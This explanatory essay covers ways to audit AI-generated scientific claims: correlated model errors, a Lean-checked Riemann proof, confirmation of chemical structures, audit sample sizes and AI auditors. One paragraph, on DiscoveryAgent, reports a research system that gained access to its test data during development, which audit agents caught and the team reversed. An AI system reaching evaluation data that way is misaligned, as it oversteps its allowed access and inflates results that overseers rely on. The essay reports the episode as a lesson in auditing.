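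*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found a lower error rate with a small open model on medical exam questions. All eight of the model's answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. The team then had models search for documents that contradicted their own unanimous answers and answer again. Across the tests, this overturned 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. The outside evidence helped, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

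Asking different models is better than asking one model repeatedly, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it.

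Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions such a group is worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict another's and 1 means that the models always fail together. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the items were ambiguous even to people, but the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes on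 the items where people mostly agreed.

The effect on a chemical structure is easiest to see with two checks first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each check accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each check accepts 10% of wrong structures and their errors are independent, both will accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.375, close to the one Kohli measured, both will accept about 4.4%.

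Now suppose three such checks, which never reject a correct structure, examine 1,000 proposed structures, of which 100 are wrong. The middle row of the table assumes that four of the wrong structures pass all three checks, perhaps because of a mistake in training data that the checks share. Each check also independently accepts one in 16 of the other 96 wrong structures, so it still misses ten in total. This gives the correlation of 0.375.

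| How the three checks err | Wrong structures that pass all three | Share of accepted structures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| With four errors in common | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| Always on the same structures | 10 | 1.1% |

A single check that misses 10% of wrong structures would let through ten out of 100. Two more such checks would reduce that to 0.1 on average if their errors were independent, but only to four if all three shared a weakness. Further checks with the same weakness would still leave four. Adding one that also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the number to 0.4. Chemists could use a synthesis or a crystal structure as that additional check.

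How much it helps to use different models depends on the task. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The model's most common answer was right for 11 problems, while the answer favoured by a panel of different models was right for 17. On graduate science questions, the panel's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Liu also measured how often the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer, and concludes that this rate is close to zero in mathematics but a real problem in science. The figures do not fully support that conclusion, because the rate was 3.0% for graduate science but 4.0% for a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

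Choosing models from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading the judgements, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families.

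The same team also tested internal consistency, using pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the test needs no answer key. Among the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78%. In the other cases, at least one of the models had accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent. Chemists face the same limit when a wrong structure fits all the links in its spectra.

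None of these studies measured shared errors among systems that propose structures from spectra, so the correlation in the table is only an illustration. Shared errors are still a real risk, because many of those systems learn from the same public databases.

### A claim with a decisive check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. There was good reason to be sceptical, because people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

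Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, including the routine-looking ones a referee may skip. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Using different programs matters because Lean's kernel, which checks each step, once had a bug that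 could have let a false proof through.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another check, run with the help of Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model found the proof. The check was not circular, because Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel determined whether the proof was valid, not Claude. Anyone can repeat the check.

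A check this strict can make a claim trustworthy even when most such claims are wrong. Suppose only one claimed proof in 1,000 is right. If a check passes every right proof and one wrong proof in ten, a proof that passes is still about 99% likely to be wrong. If the check passes only one wrong proof in a million, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Then it hardly matters how often earlier claims were wrong or whether a person or an AI system produced this one.

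People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero. The post also discusses a large set of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. In one, the code proved a corollary instead of the conjecture in the paper. Chemists made a similar mistake when they took the synthesis of macahydantoin A as support for the structure of macahydantoin B.

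Chemists have no equivalent of Lean because a structure is a claim about a physical sample. A computer can confirm that a structure obeys the rules of bonding and that a predicted spectrum follows from it, but those facts alone don't establish that the molecule in the flask has that structure. Most scientific claims, including those about a new material or the cause of a disease, also can't be verified by computation alone. Parts of them, such as a calculation or a data analysis, may still be easy to check.

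### Doubting people and machines alike

Every wrong structure in the chemical record so far came from people, so it would be odd to use that record as a reason to doubt only AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, on the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. The two proofs deserved different levels of trust because of how they had been checked, not because of who or what had written them.

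One good reason to treat agreement differently, however, is that two AI models may be more likely than two people to make the same mistake. Kohli estimates that human panels contain about twice as many independent votes as the nine models did. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Neither study included chemists, who also share textbooks, software and assumptions. The faulty NMR scripts of 2014, for example, could have given the same wrong answer in any laboratory that used them on the same type of computer. But once somebody finds a shared error, everyone knows which other results to recheck.

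Despite these objections, claims made by people or by AI still need independent evidence wherever the data leave more than one answer open. But neither the 21% from the alkaloid check nor the 1% is a valid estimate of how often AI is wrong. We can learn from chemistry which kinds of mistake to look for, but we can only find out how often a particular system makes them on a particular task by testing it.

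An unconfirmed claim may still be useful, and may well be right. Koyama points out that biologists already act on identifications that nobody has confirmed with a reference standard, and that this is sometimes reasonable. If an experiment would be informative whichever of two structures is correct, biologists don't need to settle the structure first. But a claim that a specific molecule activates a specific receptor depends on having the right molecule.

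## How to audit scientific claims made by AI

A program can propose another chemical structure at almost no cost, but a chemist needs a physical sample of the compound to confirm it. Koyama argues that this limits what laboratories can learn from programs that propose structures for metabolites (the small molecules that living things make and process), however good the programs become. To identify a metabolite at level 1, a laboratory has to buy or synthesise a reference standard. Each standard confirms one structure, so the cost of checking grows in proportion to the number of structures.

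### Structures with no known route to confirmation

The Human Metabolome Database lists 217,920 compounds, of which 193,611 were inferred rather than detected. Koyama set aside the larger molecules and the fats, most of which came from systematically combining fatty chains. He then sorted the remaining 10,645 structures by the first route to confirmation that applied.

| Route to confirmation | Structures | Share |
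|---|---|---|
| A supplier lists the compound | 7,241 | 68.0% |
| A planning program found a synthesis of three steps or fewer | 425 | 4.0% |
| The compound might crystallise well enough for electron diffraction | 1,176 | 11.0% |
| None found | 1,803 | 16.9% |

The last figure depends on Koyama's thresholds, and it ranged from 5.4% to 36.7% across 72 combinations of settings. The rule for judging whether a compound might crystallise had the largest effect, but he had not tested it against real crystals. Nearly all of the 1,803 are in the last row because the planning program found no synthesis for them. The program also failed to find one for trimethylamine, which industry makes in large quantities.

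Other features of the analysis make the problem look smaller than it is. A supplier's listing doesn't guarantee a sample good enough for level 1, and only 3,491 of the structures had a supplier that plausibly sells such material. The database also leaves out compounds nobody has thought to add. Among its 182 most speculative entries, 70.9% had no route, compared with 16.0% of the better-established ones. The range of 5 to 37% therefore describes one database and one set of tools, not the share of structures that chemists can never confirm.

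The best reply to Koyama is that automation will make synthesis much cheaper, since robots already carry out syntheses planned by software. Koyama expects robots to help, but points out that a cheaper standard still confirms only one structure, and that current platforms don't automate purification or the final measurements.

How much this matters depends on the price of confirming a structure by synthesis. If one confirmation costs $10,000, a laboratory with $1 million can confirm 100 compounds. At $100 each, it could confirm 10,000, nearly all of the structures Koyama sorted. Confirming a million structures proposed by a program would still exceed the budget, but only those that someone plans to use need to be confirmed. Cheaper synthesis could therefore solve much of the practical problem, even though costs would still grow with the number of structures.

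Koyama also writes that confirming one structure gives no information about the next candidate, which is too strong. Burton's group could judge the structure of elatenyne partly because it had made many related compounds. A failed check can expose a mistake that affects a whole family of compounds, as happened with the pyranoxanthones. A laboratory can learn how often a system is wrong without checking everything the system proposes.

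### How many claims to check

An auditor can estimate an error rate from a random sample. If the true rate is about *p* and the estimate should be within *d* of it 95% of the time, the number of checks is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a rate of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or about 250 checks. That is enough even for a system that has made a million claims. For one that has made only 1,000, about 200 are enough, because the sample then covers a large part of the total. The number of checks needed to measure an error rate therefore soon stops growing with the number of claims. But an error rate doesn't show which claims are wrong, so somebody who depends on one particular molecule still needs that molecule checked.

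An audit that finds no errors can still miss a meaningful error rate. If 5% of a system's claims were wrong, 60 random checks would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding no errors. After 60 checks without an error, an auditor can therefore rule out error rates above about 5% with roughly 95% confidence, but not a rate of 3 or 4%. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 checks without an error.

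*ORCHID* (2026) describes a collection of thermodynamic data on materials and reports an AI-assisted audit of this kind. None of 200 checks on its figures found an error, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Three of 110 values taken from the literature (2.7%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 7.7%.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors, so an auditor should also check claims that look suspicious. The auditor has to keep the two sets of results separate, because the error rate among suspicious claims will be higher than the rate among all claims. The Denver group's alkaloid check may have this bias.

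Checking only the most exciting claims causes a similar problem. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) warns that a search for the material with the best predicted property selects for wrong data. A misplaced decimal point can make an ordinary material appear to have a record value, and the search will then rank it at the top.

*Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) shows that predictions can be concentrated among a database's highest values. A language model had collected the temperatures below which materials lose all electrical resistance. About 6% of the 3,137 records were marked as predictions rather than measurements, but among records of 250 kelvin or more, the share was 41%. A labeled prediction is not an error, but someone looking for a material to make would need to know the difference.

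Lu then drew a random sample of 500 records, in proportion to the material families and temperature ranges in the database. Two other AI models checked the records against the original papers. In the first model's check, 93.4% of the records gave a value that was in the paper and belonged to the right material (95% interval 90.9% to 95.3%). The figure was 91.8% in the second model's check. One faulty record gave a temperature of 6.5 kelvin for an iron compound, but the source sentence was about films that were *not* superconducting down to 6.5 kelvin.

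The sample is well designed, but the audit tested only whether the database matched the papers. A record copied accurately from a wrong paper would still pass. Both judges were DeepSeek models, so they may make the same errors, and Lu accepts that their agreement doesn't guarantee that a record is right.

An audit should also report accuracy separately for each type of claim. Kosmos's overall accuracy combined data analyses with much less reliable interpretations, so a report with more interpretations would have scored lower even if Kosmos had done each task just as well. For chemical structures, the useful divisions are constitution, relative configuration, absolute configuration and whether the compound is new. Each accuracy rate needs its own sample size, but one reference standard can often test several of these claims at once.

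### Three checkpoints

Al-Hamoud proposes spending more on checks as a discovery moves forward. The proposal is for antibacterial natural products and has three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Stage | Check | Compounds that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crude extract | Compare spectra with libraries of known compounds | All |
| 2 | Isolated compound | Report full NMR data, accurate mass and purity | Those that passed the first checkpoint |
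| 3 | Before publication | Compute the spectra or synthesise the molecule | Those with doubtful stereocentres, unusually complex new skeletons or activity against high-priority bacteria |

Evybactin would have reached the third checkpoint because it acts against tuberculosis. An error can survive a partial check, as happened with lydiamycin A, another compound active against that family of bacteria. Chemists first revised its configuration, and only a later synthesis revealed that the constitution of a side chain was also wrong.

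Al-Hamoud says nobody has tested the three checkpoints together. Applying them to errors chemists have already found can't show how many correct structures they would delay or how many wrong ones they would miss. The third checkpoint also depends partly on somebody noticing a reason for doubt. The discoverers of macahydantoin B thought its structure followed from that of a closely related compound, so they might not have sent it for further checks. Choosing a few ordinary compounds at random for the third checkpoint would show how often this happens.

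The same principle works for other claims made by AI. A rough rule is to pay for a check when

chance that the claim is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong claim > cost of the check.

If a structure has a 10% chance of being wrong and a $500,000 project depends on it, the expected loss is $50,000, so a $10,000 confirmation is worth buying. For a $20,000 experiment, the expected loss is only $2,000, so the same confirmation would cost more than it is expected to save. This calculation assumes that the check is reliable and that people would stop the project if the structure failed. It also requires an error rate for that kind of claim, which is another reason to draw a random sample.

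Koyama warns that laboratories may also misspend the budget by choosing the compounds that are cheapest to obtain, while saying that they choose compounds for what the answer would teach them. Chemists have already studied most of the cheapest compounds, so the confirmations add little.

### What should come with a claim

An auditor can check much more of a claim if it comes with its evidence, starting with the raw data, which let others repeat the interpretation. Al-Hamoud reports that few chemists deposited raw data when a major publisher only invited them to. The *Journal of Natural Products* has required the raw NMR files for every new compound since June 2023.

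Software can do some of the first checks on deposited data. *(Semi-) Automatic Review Process for Common Compound Characterization Data in Organic Synthesis* (Huang, Tremouilhac and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for an electronic laboratory notebook and a public repository. The system first checks that the files are present and readable. It then compares the number of atoms in the chemist's list of NMR signals with the formula, and searches the mass spectrum for the expected mass. Finally, it compares each measured NMR shift with a predicted one and marks the measured shift "accept", "warning" or "reject". A chemist can overrule the result, because the prediction may be wrong.

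These checks all start from the structure the chemist proposed, so a wrong structure can pass them. The magnificines, for example, would have passed the mass check despite their wrong formula.

An AI system should publish the candidates it rejected and how well each one fitted. A reader of the littordial F paper could see that the probability calculation compared only two stereoisomers and so did not test the ring system. If a system reports only its top answer, readers can't tell how many structures it considered or whether the runner-up fitted almost as well.

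The claim should also come with a statement of which result would refute it, preferably written before the measurement. For the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄, the statement could have been that a powder with no peak near 21° does not have the predicted order. The missing peak would then have counted against the claim from the start. Writing a similar statement for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would have shown that the scans began at too high an angle to test its predicted order.

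The record for an AI system that does its own research should include the code, the data and the analyses that failed. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step, along with AI "audit agents" that can search the record, trace a claim to its source and rerun an analysis. The agents found that the system had gained access to its test data while developing a model. The team returned to an earlier saved version, blocked the access and repeated the work.

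In a study with human reviewers, those who could question an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who worked by hand. The reviewers working by hand had only the paper and the code, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of AI help from the benefit of a complete record.

### AI as the auditor

Mathematicians have begun using AI to look for errors in published work. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which the model GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from online papers and searched for counterexamples.

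| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording fails, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks some researchers had already used AI to find and fix their own mistakes in the newer papers. He also considers that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that AI helped to write, which would mean that the auditor got worse at finding errors, not that the papers improved. The 1.5% also represents only two papers, so the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 5%.

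Gehrunger writes that the counterexamples were verified but doesn't say whether people or software verified them. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician in Guadalajara, describes a smaller test in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He used AI to check a few dozen papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a paper he had co-written, where his co-author had noticed the same problem months earlier. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

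Flags like these are useful because a person can often check a counterexample in minutes, even when checking the whole proof would take weeks. Chemists rarely have such decisive evidence, because a carbon shift that doesn't fit may come from a faulty table rather than a wrong structure.

An audit of astrophysics went much worse. A widely shared post on X said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the project had screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism but had examined only 659 in detail. The computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey checked a few of the supposed errors in papers he knew. The first concerned a claim that galaxy simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that Claude's "correction" gave too much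 weight to a calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Durrett concludes that many of the errors were the AI's own. Torrey did not check a random sample of the 872, so his findings show that the total is unreliable but not how many of the supposed errors were false.

Other counts depend heavily on what the auditor looks for. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-5 checker that flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per published AI paper. A discrepancy may affect only a figure in an appendix, so neither number measures the share of papers with a wrong conclusion.

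Researchers need papers with known errors to measure how many errors an auditor misses. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built a test of this kind for policy research in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. In July 2026 the best model found 99%, on test cases with one error each. The false-alarm figures came from a different model, so they don't show how many correct papers the best model would flag.

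A good auditor needs to catch wrong claims without flagging correct ones. Before using an auditor, a laboratory could test it on a mixture of correct and incorrect claims that aren't labeled. For structures, these could come from compounds that chemists have since confirmed or revised, provided the auditor had not seen the answers in training. During the audit, people should check a random sample of the claims it flags and another of the claims it passes. Checking the flagged claims measures false alarms, and checking the passed claims is the only way to find out what the auditor is missing. A different model may share the original system's mistakes, so for a chemical structure at least some of the checks should involve a physical sample of the compound.

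### 1,000 structures and 100 confirmations

Suppose an AI system has proposed structures for 1,000 compounds in plant extracts, and a laboratory can confirm only 100 of them against reference standards. Before starting, the laboratory decides to count a wrong constitution or relative configuration as an error and to record absolute configuration separately.

The laboratory plans expensive experiments on 20 of the compounds, so it will confirm all 20 structures. It runs cheap checks on the other 980, such as searching databases for matching carbon shifts and comparing measured spectra with computed ones. These checks flag 180 structures and pass 800.

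That leaves 80 confirmations to divide between the two groups. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the number for each group should be proportional to

*N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is the share of it expected to be wrong. If the laboratory guesses 50% for the flagged structures and 4% for the others, this gives 180 × 0.5 = 90 and 800 × 0.196 = 157. The best split is therefore about 29 to 51, which the laboratory rounds to 30 and 50. It chooses the compounds in each group at random. The results below are invented.

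| Group | Structures | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for planned experiments | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Flagged | 180 | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 50 | 2 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 21 | 126 |

The laboratory found errors in 21 of its 100 checks, but it deliberately checked a larger share of the doubtful structures, so the estimated overall error rate is 12.6%. The *ORCHID* audit made a similar adjustment. In one sample, 94.5% of the records were safe to use, but weighting each group by its size gave an estimate of 97.6% for the whole collection.

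The 95% interval for the 12.6% estimate runs from about 9% to 21%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 800 structures that passed the quick checks. Two errors in a sample of 50 are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, or between nine and more than 100 wrong structures among the 800.

If the laboratory had used all 100 confirmations on flagged structures, it would have found about 50 errors but learned nothing about the 800. If it had drawn all 100 at random from the full list, it would have measured the overall error rate about equally well, but found only about 13 errors and checked about two of the 20 compounds it needed most.

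Suppose the laboratory cannot obtain standards for eight of the 50 unflagged compounds, a share close to the 17% in Koyama's analysis. It should report those eight as unresolved. Replacing them with compounds that are easy to buy would tilt the sample towards well-studied molecules, which the system probably identifies more reliably. If two of the other 42 structures were wrong, the sample would contain between two and ten wrong structures, or 4% to 20%, before allowing for chance.

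Once the laboratory has all 100 results, it can cancel the experiments planned for the four wrong compounds. About half of the 150 flagged structures it did not check are probably wrong, so it should treat all 150 as unidentified. It can publish the other 750 as unconfirmed proposals, with the estimated error rate of 4% and its interval. It should also look for a common cause among the 21 errors. If several came from the same misread signal, it can search the remaining 900 structures for that signal without buying another standard. When the developer updates the system, the laboratory will need to check a new sample, because the old error rate may not apply to the new version.
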